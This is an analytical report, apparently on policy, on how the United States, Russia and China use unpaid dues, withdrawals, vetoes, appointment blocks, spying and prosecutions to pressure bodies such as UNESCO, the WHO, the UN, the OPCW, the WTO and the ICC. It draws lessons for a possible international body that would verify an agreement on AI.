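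The 8 per cent figure slightly understates UNESCO's dependence on American money, however, because it counts voluntary contributions. The American share of the dues was still about 22 per cent, and dues pay for most of the permanent staff. According to a budget paper from IOC-UNESCO, the agency's ocean science commission, the General Conference in November 2025 approved a two-year budget of $610 million, with dues of $342.7 million for 2026 and $267.3 million for 2027. The second figure is lower because the United States and Nicaragua, a very small contributor, will both have left by then. The conference also asked for a fallback plan of $534.6 million in case the two countries did not pay for 2026 either. The difference between the two plans, about $75 million, is one year of their dues.

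Members added a one-off supplement of $31 million, including $8 million that the departing countries had advanced to UNESCO's working capital fund. IOC-UNESCO calls the supplement short-term relief.

Under the fallback plan, the ocean commission gets 23 per cent less than in 2024–25. It keeps all 34.5 of its regular posts, so the whole cut falls on its budget for everything else, including training and data systems. That budget drops from $9.0 million to $3.9 million. But a quarter of the posts were empty in early 2026, and the commission could not appoint anyone until UNESCO's board approved a budget in April, according to IOC-UNESCO's *Update on the Programme & Budget 2026-2027*.

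*Review of management and administration* (Goitsemang, 2026), a UN inspector's report, confirms that voluntary contributions are now central to keeping UNESCO running. It also finds that the agency's budgeting is rigid and takes too little account of risk, which is surprising after fifteen years of trouble with one contributor.

### The WHO's two notices

The WHO had much more American money to lose than UNESCO. HHS, the US health department, says the United States had recently paid the WHO each year an average of $111 million in dues and about $570 million in voluntary contributions. More than four-fifths of the money was voluntary, so Washington could stop paying that share without breaking any rule.

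President Trump first gave notice of withdrawal from the WHO in July 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The withdrawal would have taken effect after a year, but President Biden cancelled it on his first day in office in January 2021. Trump restarted it with Executive Order 14155 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, and the United States gave formal notice two days later. Over the next year the United States stopped all funding and recalled its staff from WHO offices. It declared its withdrawal complete on 22 January 2026.

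CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) gives the official reasons for leaving. It says the WHO was slow to declare an emergency in early 2020 and to acknowledge airborne spread, that its leaders praised China's response despite signs that China was suppressing information, and that it did not reform itself afterwards. It also criticizes the WHO's report on the origins of COVID-19 for rejecting the possibility that scientists created the virus, even though China had withheld data.

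Some of this criticism is fair. An independent panel set up at the request of the WHO's members concluded in 2021 that the WHO could have declared an emergency about a week before it did so on 30 January 2020. But the panel also found that many governments wasted the month after the declaration, and the WHO can hardly be blamed for that.

The complaint about money is weaker. Fierce Healthcare's *US to officially exit WHO despite unpaid fees totaling $260M* reports that the 2025 order objected to "unfairly onerous payments" compared with those of more populous countries such as China. But the WHO bases its dues on the UN's scale, which measures capacity to pay, so a large population does not in itself raise a country's share. China's share on that scale is now almost as large as America's. The two countries differed widely in their voluntary contributions, which the United States could have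 reduced without leaving.

WHO (2026) responded that the withdrawal "makes both the United States and the world less safe". Dawn's *WHO chief says turmoil creates chance for reset* (2026) reports that Rubio and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., accused the WHO of having "tarnished and trashed" America's contributions to it, and that the WHO replied, "The reverse is true". The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that the dispute was about cooperation and that money could be adjusted.

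The WHO had made no finding against the United States when Washington first gave notice of withdrawal in 2020. Washington complained that the WHO had been too gentle with China, so the first notice is closest to general retrenchment. The second exit barely counts as a case of mixed motives, because the official reasons include the report on the origins of COVID-19. Washington rejects that specific finding, although China was the country that stood to lose from a different conclusion.

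### Can a member leave without paying?

The WHO's constitution has no exit clause. Steven Solomon, the organisation's principal legal officer, says the drafters left one out deliberately because they thought fighting disease required every country to belong. The United States is the only member with a right to leave, which Congress reserved when the country joined in 1948. It must give one year's notice and pay in full what it owes for the organisation's current fiscal year. The other members accepted these terms.

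The United States gave the notice but did not pay. It owes about $260 million for 2024 and 2025, or nearly $280 million by some counts. The State Department told NPR that it would pay nothing before leaving because the pandemic had already cost Americans too much. Washington later claimed that the 1948 terms do not require payment. Michigan Public's *The U.S. says its divorce from WHO is final on Jan. 22* (2026) notes that this claim contradicts the text of those terms.

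The dispute is over whether the United States had to pay its dues as a condition of leaving the WHO, or could leave and still owe them. Congress's wording strongly suggests that payment was a condition. Lawrence Gostin, a professor of global health law at Georgetown University, calls leaving without paying "unlawful", though he sees nothing that could stop the president. Brett Schaefer, now at the American Enterprise Institute, replies that a sovereign country may leave when it likes. His view fits the practical position, since the WHO can't make American officials attend meetings, but it gives no legal reason to ignore a condition that Congress wrote. The phrase "current fiscal year" is less clear, because it could also cover dues for 2026 and may not cover older arrears.

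Solomon said that it was up to the other members to decide whether the exit had taken effect. They have mostly avoided the question. In February 2026 the WHO's Executive Board left the matter to the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of all members, according to Ahram Online's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May*. In May the Assembly agreed, without debate, to suspend America's vote from May 2027 if the arrears remain unpaid. The decision implies that the United States is still a member, because only members have votes to suspend. Gian Luca Burci, a former WHO legal counsel, drew that conclusion in Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s*.

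The suspension does not hurt the United States while it stays away, but it keeps the debt on the books, and more dues will build up each year. It also makes a return easier. When seven Soviet-bloc countries tried to leave in 1949 and 1950, the WHO listed them as "inactive" and later let them resume their seats for a fraction of what they owed.

Argentina is a harder case, because it announced its exit after Trump's order and had never reserved a right to leave. Think Global Health's *Argentina, the WHO, and an Exit Door That Doesn't Exist* reports that Tedros advised the Executive Board not to accept the notice as effective. In May the Assembly took note of it and decided that no further action was desirable for now. Israel told the Board that it faced pressure at home to leave as well. Members that insisted too firmly on the rules might have started a quarrel with several countries at once.

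### What the WHO cut

After the United States announced its withdrawal, the WHO cut its planned base budget for 2026–27 by 21 per cent, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. In May 2025 it was still $1.7 billion short, according to eNCA's *WHO restructures, cuts budget after US withdrawal*. That month its members agreed to raise assessed contributions by 20 per cent, after a similar rise for the previous budget. The new increase should bring in $90 million a year, about an eighth of what the United States had been giving.

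The WHO halved its senior management team and cut nearly a quarter of its staff. Fierce Healthcare put the expected losses at more than 2,000 jobs by mid-2026. The American exit was the main cause, but other governments were also cutting their health aid.

The exit could hurt the United States as well. Gostin warns that the country could lose access to the WHO's influenza network, which helps scientists choose the strains for each year's vaccine. On the day the exit took effect, American health officials were discussing whether to send scientists to the next meeting on flu vaccines. Even Schaefer, who defends the exit, hopes the country can keep taking part in the WHO's system for spotting outbreaks, because building another would be very difficult.

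### The 66 organisations

Based on a review he had ordered eleven months earlier, Trump issued a memorandum in January 2026 ordering withdrawal from 66 organisations, 35 outside the UN and 31 within it. Many of the UN bodies are offices or committees that no country joins separately, so the text in the Federal Register defines withdrawal from them as ending participation or funding as far as the law allows. Hardly any of the 66 had made a finding against the United States, and perhaps none had in the strict sense. The Commission for Environmental Cooperation probably comes closest. It examines complaints that the United States, Canada or Mexico is failing to enforce its own environmental laws, but its reports set out the facts without deciding whether a country broke a rule.

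### Automatic and discretionary cuts, with and without warning

| Loss | What set it off | Warning | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO, 1984 | President's decision | One year | About 25 per cent of dues |
| UNESCO, 2011 | Laws of 1990 and 1994 | Laws long known, but payment stopped at once | 22 per cent of dues |
| WHO, 2025 | President's decision | One year's notice of exit, but funding stopped during it | About $680 million a year |
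| UNESCO, 2026 | President's decision | Seventeen months | About 22 per cent of dues, or 8 per cent of the total budget |

An automatic funding cut is easy to foresee and very hard to stop. UNESCO's members could read the two American laws that required the cut before they voted on Palestine. After the vote they had nobody to bargain with, because the American president also wanted to keep paying but had no power to do so. The cut lasted more than eleven years. Leaving the WHO was the president's choice, so Biden could cancel the first withdrawal notice in a day. A government can also bargain with a discretionary cut by offering to restore the money in return for a concession. But a new president can reverse the decision again, as Trump did at both organisations, so the body can't safely hire people on the assumption that a return will last.

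A law that imposes an automatic penalty probably works better as a threat than as a punishment. The state loses nothing if the law deters a decision, but if it fails to, as in 2011, the state has to carry out the penalty even when its own government thinks this is a mistake. The United States lost its vote at UNESCO this way, and then had to amend its law to win back influence.

Notice of exit helps a body only if the departing state keeps paying until it leaves. The WHO had a full year's notice, but the United States stopped its voluntary contributions during that year and left two years of dues unpaid. In 2011 UNESCO had no time to plan, so it cut whatever spending it could stop quickly, such as travel, consultants and vacant posts, regardless of importance. In 2025 UNESCO had time to prepare two budgets, one with the United States' final dues and one without them.

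UNESCO had spent seven years finding other donors, which probably helped it more than the seventeen months' notice. But voluntary donors have their own aims. Cottiero and Haggard describe how China earmarks its gifts to UNESCO for projects such as education partnerships in Africa and activities that complement China's own infrastructure programme. Such gifts raise an agency's total budget but don't pay for the permanent staff whom the lost dues had supported.

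## What can a large payer do while it stays a member?

A member of an international body can stop paying and keep voting for about two years. It can also use its vote against the people who run the body or serve as its judges. The United States has done this at the UN, the chemical weapons organisation and the World Trade Organization (WTO), while China has mostly just paid late.

### Withheld dues at the United Nations

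The United States paid none of its dues to the UN's regular budget in 2025, as Yeo (2026) told a House committee. The administration also took back $2 billion that Congress had approved for the accounts that fund American contributions to the UN. In January 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres warned of "imminent financial collapse", and the next month the United States paid $160 million. In May the UN put the American debt at $2.04 billion for the regular budget, $2.2 billion for peacekeeping and $44 million for tribunals, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt*, though the US government says it owes much less.

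On 4 August the State Department told Congress that it planned to pay $725 million towards the regular budget and $125 million for peacekeeping in Haiti and the Democratic Republic of Congo, according to Associated Press' *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes* (2026). The $725 million arrived in mid-September, a few days after $102 million for peacekeeping, according to Karymova's *Дюжаррик* (2026). At the end of September the United States still owed $2.95 billion for peacekeeping and $1.31 billion for the regular budget, a total of $4.26 billion, according to Congressional Research Service figures cited in Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026).

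The peacekeeping debt therefore grew by about $750 million between May and September, even though Washington made a payment. Congress's 25 per cent cap explains only a little of this growth, because the UN charges 26.15 per cent and the difference comes to roughly $60 million a year at present budgets. The cap would have allowed Washington to pay most of the new debt.

American critics of the UN reasonably complain that votes in the General Assembly don't reflect what members pay. Schaefer (2026) told the same committee that the UN charges the United States about $2.2 billion for 2026, while the smallest payers owe less than $40,000 and have an equal vote. The United States also wants nine reforms before it releases more money, according to *US Won't Pay UN Dues Unless China Cuts Contributions*, a news story about two American diplomatic notes. The reforms include a new pension system, less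 business-class travel, fewer senior posts, smaller peacekeeping missions and limits on China's influence.

These demands are about cost and power, and would make sense even if the UN had never criticised the United States. The part of the debt that looks most like retaliation is small. The United States is holding back about $153.4 million in what it calls "policy-based withholdings", including $10.6 million meant for the Human Rights Council, which it accuses of bias against Israel. The council's share is about 0.5 per cent of what the United States owed the regular budget in May.

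China's dues to the UN's regular budget are about $690 million for 2026. By 18 August, 129 of the UN's 193 members had paid in full, but China had not. As of June, it had also paid only part of its 2026 dues to the organisation that monitors nuclear tests, according to CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026). China pays in the end, but the UN has to pay salaries every month. If a fifth of its income arrives in the autumn, the UN has to freeze hiring in the spring. Human Rights Watch's *UN Takes Key Step to Ease Financial Crisis Fueled by US, China* (2026) blames both countries for the UN's difficulties.

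The General Assembly cut the UN's regular budget for 2026 by about 7 per cent, to $3.45 billion, and eliminated about 2,900 posts. The Spokesman-Review reports that this budget was still roughly $200 million more than Guterres had proposed. The UN cut peacekeeping more deeply, ordering its missions in October 2025 to reduce their personnel by 25 per cent, a reduction that Yeo puts at more than 13,000 people.

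### How to owe billions and keep the vote

Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly once its arrears reach its dues for the previous two full years. The arrears calculation combines the regular budget, peacekeeping and the tribunals. The Assembly can make an exception if circumstances beyond the member's control prevented it from paying.

Suppose the imaginary body with the $100 million budget had the same rule. A member that owed $22 million a year could let almost $44 million go unpaid before it lost its vote. Once its debt neared that limit, it would have to pay about $22 million a year to keep its vote, but it would never have to pay off the existing debt.

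casquebleu's *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?* (2025), a post by the former UN official Eugene Chen, works out how close the United States was to the limit. It owed about $3.9 billion at the end of September 2025, slightly too little to lose its vote in 2026. Chen expected the debt to pass $5.3 billion during 2026, which would cost the United States its vote in 2027 unless it paid something like $1 billion. He thought it very unlikely that Washington would pay so much.

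InfoQuest's *สหรัฐยอมจ่าย 725 ล้านดอลล์ให้ UN หวังรักษาสิทธิออกเสียงใน UNGA* (2026) reports that US payments in February and September 2026 came to $987 million, and that a UN spokesman then said the United States no longer risked losing its vote in 2027. Washington gave no immediate reason for the September payment, but the total is so close to Chen's estimate that it probably paid mainly to keep its vote.

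A member can also choose which bills to pay. The UN charges separately for each peacekeeping mission, so the United States could pay for the missions in Haiti and Congo and leave others short. Every dollar it paid still counted equally towards keeping its vote in the General Assembly. Article 19 is also less of a threat to the United States than to members without a permanent seat on the Security Council, because it would keep its vote and veto in the Council even if it lost its Assembly vote.

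The Assembly has been reluctant to apply the rule to a great power. By 1964 the Soviet Union had passed the two-year limit because it refused to pay for peacekeeping in Congo and the Middle East. The International Court of Justice had advised two years earlier that these were expenses of the organisation, which all members had to share. The United States wanted the Soviet Union to lose its vote. To avoid a confrontation, the Assembly went through nearly all of its 1964–65 session without formal votes. The United States dropped this demand in August 1965 and announced that it, too, would feel free to refuse payment if it had strong enough reasons.

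The United States came close to the limit in 1999. Congress agreed that year to pay $926 million of old debts in stages if the UN met a list of conditions. In December 2000 the General Assembly lowered the maximum share of the regular budget that any member pays from 25 to 22 per cent, which helped only the United States. This is good evidence that withholding can win a permanent discount, but not that it can change a finding, because the members were bargaining over their bills and each could calculate what a deal would cost.

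### Repaying money that never arrived

Until June 2026, the UN's own financial rules made unpaid dues more damaging. If the UN did not spend its whole budget, it had to return the remainder to its members as credits against their next dues, even when it had underspent only because members had not paid.

The UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said in July 2026 that he expected to collect about 90 per cent of the year's dues. On a budget of $3.45 billion, that would leave about $345 million unpaid. If the UN spent only what it collected, it would end the year with that amount of its budget unspent but no cash to return. Under the old rule, it would still have to take the same amount off its members' next bills. It would then start the following year a tenth short before anyone had missed a payment, and would have to underspend again.

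The effect grew each time. Guterres told members in October 2025 that the credits would take about $300 million at the start of 2026 and might take $600 million, nearly a fifth of the budget, in January 2027.

On 30 June 2026 the General Assembly agreed to a four-year trial in which the UN returns unspent money only if it has the cash, according to Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026). This stops one year's arrears from shrinking the next year's budget. It probably helps less with late payment, because the UN does have the cash when a contribution arrives in December, and may still have to return whatever it had no time to spend. The new method also doesn't make members pay. They owed more than $6.5 billion across the UN's regular, peacekeeping and tribunal budgets when the Assembly voted, and Human Rights Watch's *United Nations Funding Crisis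 and Human Rights* (2026) warned three weeks later that severe funding problems remained.

### Weapons inspectors without money

The UN is enormous and does many kinds of work. A body that checked an agreement on AI would look more like the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which verifies that states have destroyed their chemical weapons and inspects commercial chemical plants to make sure nobody is producing new ones. The OPCW has a small specialist staff and a budget of about €83 million, a fifth of which comes from one member.

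In October 2026, *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) described how the United States was restricting money for weapons verification. The OPCW is the best-documented case. The United States owed it $17 million for 2026, under a budget that Washington had voted for. *Donald Trump should fund OPCW amid Iran chemical weapons threat*, a Jerusalem Post article by Andrea Stricker and the chemical weapons expert Gregory Koblentz, reported that Washington had paid only about 20 per cent of that by mid-November. This left about $13.6 million unpaid.

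The damage took most of a year to appear. In July the OPCW's independent financial advisers warned that it might have to cancel or postpone inspections, perhaps from mid-August (Erath, 2026, *Time To Fund the OPCW*). By October the organisation had used up its emergency reserve. On 23 November its director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that it was about €20 million short, nearly a quarter of its budget, according to Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作* (2026). She had ordered every branch of the secretariat to pause its operations from 1 December and review the plans for 2027.

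The United States owed about €12 million of the missing €20 million, and other late payers owed the rest. The OPCW could probably have lasted longer with either debt alone. A body that spent evenly through the year and lost a quarter of its income would run out of money at the end of September, so the OPCW's reserve and any savings it made kept it running for about two more months.

Washington supports the destruction of banned munitions in Syria, but *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that the pause could stop it. OPCW inspectors confirmed in May that searchers had found dozens of chemical weapons left over from Bashar al-Assad's rule, and in August they verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. Nineteen questions about Syria's declared stocks are still open.

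No adverse finding explains the cut. The State Department said it constantly assesses whether the OPCW can spend American taxpayers' money responsibly and wants the organisation to be as effective as possible within its budget, according to Prime's *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post report. Erath thinks the cut reflects a general scepticism about international organisations. His view fits the OPCW's recent work, which has mostly embarrassed Russia and the former government of Syria. By the test in the first section, the cut is general retrenchment.

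The OPCW did nothing to provoke the United States and still had to order its inspectors to stop, so an AI body that had just found the United States in breach of an agreement should expect at least as much disruption. The OPCW's members had seen the problem coming and recognised the "negative consequences of the late payments" for operations in their decision on the 2026–27 budget (OPCW, 2025), but this did not bring in the money.

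### The removal of José Bustani

The United States had used its dues against the OPCW before, that time to remove the organisation's head, José Bustani. Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, had led the OPCW since it opened in 1997. In 2000 its members unanimously gave him a second term, to run until May 2005. Early in 2002 the Bush administration asked Brazil to recall him, and Brazil refused. In March the administration called for a no-confidence vote in the OPCW's Executive Council but fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed.

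It then called a special conference of all the members and threatened to withhold its contribution, about 22 per cent of the budget, if Bustani stayed. On 22 April 2002 the conference dismissed him, though all the members had supported him two years earlier. The vote was 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions. Abstentions did not count towards the two-thirds majority, so a third of the OPCW's 145 members were enough to remove him.

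The two sides still disagree about why Bustani was dismissed. American officials accused him of mismanaging the organisation, quarrelling with members and seeking roles for the OPCW that it should not have. Bustani says he was removed for trying to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention. OPCW inspectors could then have gone to Iraq, and might have weakened the American case for the war that began eleven months after his dismissal. John Bolton, the State Department official who led the campaign against him, rejects this and says Bustani was incompetent.

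Both accounts have some support. The OPCW really was short of money in 2001 and had cut back its inspections, though this was partly because members paid late. The timing fits Bustani's account. But a separate team of UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 with Washington's agreement, and their failure to find any banned weapons did not prevent the invasion, so it is not obvious that the OPCW's inspectors would have been a greater obstacle. The fairest judgment is that the United States had mixed motives. If Bustani is right, it acted to prevent a finding about another country that nobody had yet made.

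Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the tribunal could not review a political decision by its member states. In July 2003 the judges rejected that argument and set the dismissal aside. They reasoned that the head of an organisation is an international civil servant like its other staff, and that such civil servants can't be independent if member states may end a fixed term at will. They awarded him his pay for the rest of the term and €50,000 in moral damages.

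The judgment came too late to affect who ran the OPCW, because Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina had already been director-general for a year. The OPCW had to pay the damages, so the state that had organised the dismissal bore only its usual share of the organisation's costs.

A similar threat failed in July 2026, when the UN General Assembly voted to extend the term of Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, despite an American warning about funding. Türk's post is more exposed to this kind of pressure than most because his office publishes reports on abuses in many countries, including powerful ones.

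The threat had probably lost much of its force because Washington was hardly paying anyway. In 2002 the OPCW's members could expect American money to keep coming if they dismissed Bustani. By July 2026 the United States had paid $160 million towards a debt of several billion, and nobody could be sure that giving way over Türk would bring in more. The warning also proved weaker than it sounded, since two months after the vote the United States paid its $725 million into the regular budget, which partly funds Türk's office.

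### How the WTO lost its appeals court

The United States needed 47 other votes to dismiss Bustani. At the WTO it could on its own block the appointment of appeal judges, because members appoint them by consensus and a single objection is enough to stop an appointment.

When one WTO member accuses another of breaking trade rules, a panel of experts hears the case first. The losing side could then appeal to the Appellate Body, whose seven members served four-year terms, renewable once. Three of them heard each appeal, and their ruling became binding unless every WTO member, including the winner, agreed to reject it.

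In 2016 the Obama administration blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang of South Korea on the WTO's Appellate Body, and said openly that it did so because it objected to rulings he had helped to write. From 2017 the Trump administration blocked every appointment. The terms of two of the last three members ended in December 2019, leaving too few to hear a case, and the final member left in November 2020. The Biden administration kept the block in place.

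Some of the American complaints concerned procedure. The Appellate Body often missed its 90-day deadline and let members finish cases after their terms had expired. The United States also accused it of giving opinions on questions it did not need to decide, of re-examining facts and national laws that were matters for the panels, and of treating its earlier rulings as binding precedents.

Other complaints concerned rulings against the United States. Several dealt with "zeroing", a way of calculating the duty on goods that a company sells abroad for less than at home. Suppose a firm makes one export sale at $10 below its home price and another at $10 above it. On average, it charges the same abroad as at home. With zeroing, the importing country counts the extra $10 on the second sale as zero, so the firm still appears to be dumping and has to pay a duty. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled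 against this method. In 2011 it also decided that a Chinese company does not count as a "public body" merely because the state owns it, which made it harder for the United States to impose duties on goods that benefit from such companies' cheap loans and supplies.

The procedural complaints had some merit, and many governments shared them. In late 2019 David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador to the WTO, drafted a decision that would have restated the 90-day limit, barred unnecessary opinions and confirmed that rulings do not create binding precedents. The United States rejected it, saying that the Appellate Body would ignore new rules as it had ignored the old ones. This suggests that the procedural faults were not the main US concern. The later blockade is still best described as having mixed motives, because it kept out candidates who had never ruled on anything.

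Panels still hear cases, but because of the blockade, any government that loses can appeal to a court with no judges, and the panel's report then never becomes binding. The United States did this after a panel found in September 2020 that its tariffs on Chinese goods broke WTO rules, and again after it lost cases over its steel and aluminium tariffs in December 2022. India, Indonesia and others have done the same, so the United States can also win a case without its exporters benefiting.

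Washington has since put pressure on the WTO's budget as well. Le Poidevin (2026), in *WTO plans 10% budget cut as US falls back into arrears*, reports that the organisation planned to cut spending by about a tenth, freeze hiring and employ fewer short-term staff after the United States fell behind on its dues and more members paid late.

A group of members led by the European Union built a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, which began work in April 2020. It relies on an existing WTO rule that lets two countries settle a dispute by arbitration if both agree. Its members agree in advance to let the loser of a case between them appeal to three arbitrators from a pool of ten, and to accept the result. Appointments to the pool don't need American consent. China, Japan, Canada, Brazil, Australia and Britain have joined.

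The arbitrators issued their first award in December 2022, in a dispute between the EU and Colombia over frozen chips, and the arrangement has handled few appeals since. It also binds only the countries that join it. The EU can therefore get a final ruling against China, but if it wins a case against the United States, Washington can still appeal to the court that has no judges.

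## How have Russia and China put pressure on bodies that report on them?

Any WTO member could have blocked the appointment of appeal judges, as the United States did. In the UN Security Council, only the five permanent members, including Russia and China, can block a decision alone, by vetoing it. Some UN investigative bodies have mandates that the Council must renew every year or so, so a permanent member can close them by vetoing the renewal. Russia closed two bodies this way, one in 2017 and one in 2024.

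### Russian vetoes on Syria and North Korea

The Security Council set up the Joint Investigative Mechanism in August 2015, with Russia's support, to name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria's civil war. In 2016 its investigators blamed the forces of President Bashar al-Assad, Russia's ally, for chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for a mustard gas attack. By October 2017 they were about to report on Khan Shaykhun, a Syrian town where the nerve agent sarin had killed dozens of people in April.

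Two days before that report was due, the United States asked the Council to renew the mandate for a year. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, wanted to wait until 7 November so that members could read the report first. The Council refused, and he vetoed the renewal. Eleven members voted for it, and China and Kazakhstan abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*. His request seemed reasonable because the mandate still had three weeks to run, but Uruguay's ambassador said waiting was risky because a late renewal in 2016 had kept the mechanism idle for six months, and many experienced staff had left.

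The report blamed the Syrian government for the sarin. Russia now had the report it had asked to see, and on 16 November it vetoed a second American draft. A rival draft with the changes Russia wanted also failed. The next day Russia vetoed a one-month extension, and the mechanism closed. *UN Security Council Vetoes are Normalizing Chemical Warfare* (2017), from the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, describes the extension as a technical step to give members more time to negotiate.

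Russia rejected the investigators' findings and wanted substantial reform before they continued, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*. Some criticism of their methods was fair. They never visited Khan Shaykhun because they considered it too dangerous, and Egypt, which had voted for renewal in October, also wanted site visits. But another month would have given members time to negotiate such changes. Under the test in the first section, Russia's use of the veto was a declared reprisal, although Russia was protecting an ally rather than itself.

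The second body was a panel of eight experts who reported on how North Korea evaded UN sanctions. The Council had renewed its mandate unanimously for 14 years. On 28 March 2024, thirteen members voted to renew it, China abstained and Russia vetoed, so the panel closed at the end of April. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* gives both governments' reasons. Russia's representative said that the sanctions had no end date and hurt ordinary North Koreans, and that the experts relied on newspaper headlines and poor photographs. Russia had wanted a one-year limit on the sanctions themselves as a condition of renewing the panel. China's representative agreed that sanctions should not last indefinitely.

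Those are serious objections to the sanctions, but the veto left every sanction in force and removed only the experts who checked whether states obeyed them. The American representative said Russia cast the veto because the panel had begun, in the previous year, to report on violations by Russia, which was buying North Korean shells and missiles for its war in Ukraine. Russia's representative replied that Western governments wanted to use the panel "to channel unfounded insinuations against the Russian Federation". His reply came close to confirming that the panel's work on Russia was one reason for the veto, so the case belongs at least under mixed motives.

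In October 2024 the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up a replacement outside the UN, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Its first report, in May 2025, was about military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. Russia can't veto the team's mandate, but the other ten members are all allies or close partners of the United States, so governments that distrust Washington can dismiss the team's reports more easily than those of a UN panel on which Russian and Chinese experts served.

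### The chemical weapons organisation in 2018

Russia has no veto at the OPCW. After the Syria mechanism closed, Britain and 30 other countries proposed that the OPCW's own staff should name whoever used chemical weapons in Syria. Until then, its inspectors could only say whether an attack had happened. McLeish's *Chemical weapons* describes the votes that followed.

Members adopted the British proposal on 27 June 2018 by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions. Russia objected that only the Security Council may take coercive measures against states, and that naming a culprit is part of that power. Other opponents said that members would first have to amend the Chemical Weapons Convention. This was a fair legal question, because the convention does not expressly give the staff the task of naming culprits. But naming a culprit does not in itself coerce anyone, and Russia's position would have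 returned the matter to the Security Council, where Russia could veto an investigation.

The opponents then turned to the budget. In October the OPCW's draft budget for 2019 won 27 votes in the 41-member Executive Council, one short of the two-thirds majority it needed. In November China and Russia asked the full membership to send the plans for the new team to a working group, and lost by 82 votes to 30. The members then passed the budget by 99 votes to 27. China, which voted against it, called for an end to the "present atmosphere of polarity and politicization", according to Radio Farda. The opponents voted against the whole budget over a team that would take up about 3 per cent of it. Dawn (2018) reported that the team would cost €2 million to €2.5 million out of just under €70 million.

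The Investigation and Identification Team survived, and in January 2026 the OPCW published the team's fifth report, on a 2016 attack at Kafr Zeita (OPCW 2026). SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, counts six attacks that the team has attributed to Assad's forces.

Russia has lost influence in the OPCW. In November 2026 it failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the Executive Council, receiving 46 votes, fewer than Poland or Estonia, the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported. Russia's ambassador, Vladimir Tarabrin, complained that countries with common military and political interests now held more than a third of the seats, according to the Russian state news site Vesti.

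Russia also tried to spy on the OPCW. On 13 April 2018 Dutch intelligence officers stopped four men from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, beside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague. The men had hidden an antenna in a car parked at the hotel next door to intercept the OPCW's wireless network, according to DW's *Russia tried to hack OPCW, says Netherlands* (2018). The OPCW was then working on the poisoning in England of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, and on an attack on Douma in Syria. Both cases embarrassed Moscow. The men allegedly planned to travel on to a Swiss laboratory that analysed samples for the OPCW.

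The Dutch expelled the four men that day and announced the operation in October. Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova dismissed the accusations as "big fantasies", according to DutchNews' *Russian attempt to hack chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague thwarted* (2018). McLeish reports that the OPCW found no evidence that the men had obtained anything. The OPCW still had to ask its members for more money for computer security.

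Spying, unlike a veto, can help a government before inspectors publish any findings. If the government learns what inspectors know and who told them, it can prepare a rebuttal or frighten a witness. The ICC is also a target for spies. In 2022 the Dutch turned back a Russian military intelligence (GRU) officer who had won an internship at the court under a false Brazilian identity.

### Criminal charges against the ICC's judges

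On 17 March 2023 the ICC issued warrants for Putin and his children's rights commissioner, Maria Lvova-Belova. Three days later Russian investigators opened a criminal case against Karim Khan and three judges. The Moscow City Court convicted Khan and eight judges in their absence on 12 December 2025. It sentenced Khan to 15 years in prison and the judges to between three and a half and 15 years, according to The Moscow Times (2025).

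The court found them guilty of prosecuting people they knew to be innocent, of illegal detention, and of preparing to attack a foreign state's representative in order to provoke war. Mediazona (2025), an independent Russian news site, observes that the last charge effectively treats prosecuting Putin as an act of war.

Russian prosecutors said the judges had no legal grounds for the warrants. Russia defends Putin much as the United States defends Netanyahu, arguing that his country never joined the court and that a serving leader is immune. Even if these arguments are right, they show only that the court lacked jurisdiction. A judge who is wrong about her court's powers has not committed a crime, and the usual remedy is an appeal. JURIST's *UN experts denounce Russia conviction of ICC prosecutor* (2026) reports that UN human rights experts called the convictions a "flagrant violation of international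 law".

The sentences can take effect only if the convicted people enter Russia or a country willing to hand them over. A Russian law of April 2023 may matter more to the court's investigations. Under it, anyone who helps carry out decisions of international bodies to which Russia does not belong can be imprisoned for up to five years. A Russian witness who sends documents to The Hague therefore has reason to fear prosecution, much as American lawyers did under Executive Order 14203.

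### Unpaid dues at the Council of Europe

Russia seldom pays a large enough share of a body's budget to threaten it by withholding dues. The Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union and oversees the European Court of Human Rights, was an exception. Russia was one of its 47 members and paid about €33 million a year, or 7 per cent of the budget.

In April 2014 the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, which is made up of members of national parliaments, condemned Russia's annexation of Crimea and took away the Russian delegates' votes. Russia called this illegitimate, arguing that only voters should be able to strip lawmakers of their rights, according to TASS, the Russian state news agency. From 2016 its delegates stayed away, and in July 2017 Russia stopped paying its contributions to the Council, openly in retaliation for the Assembly's actions.

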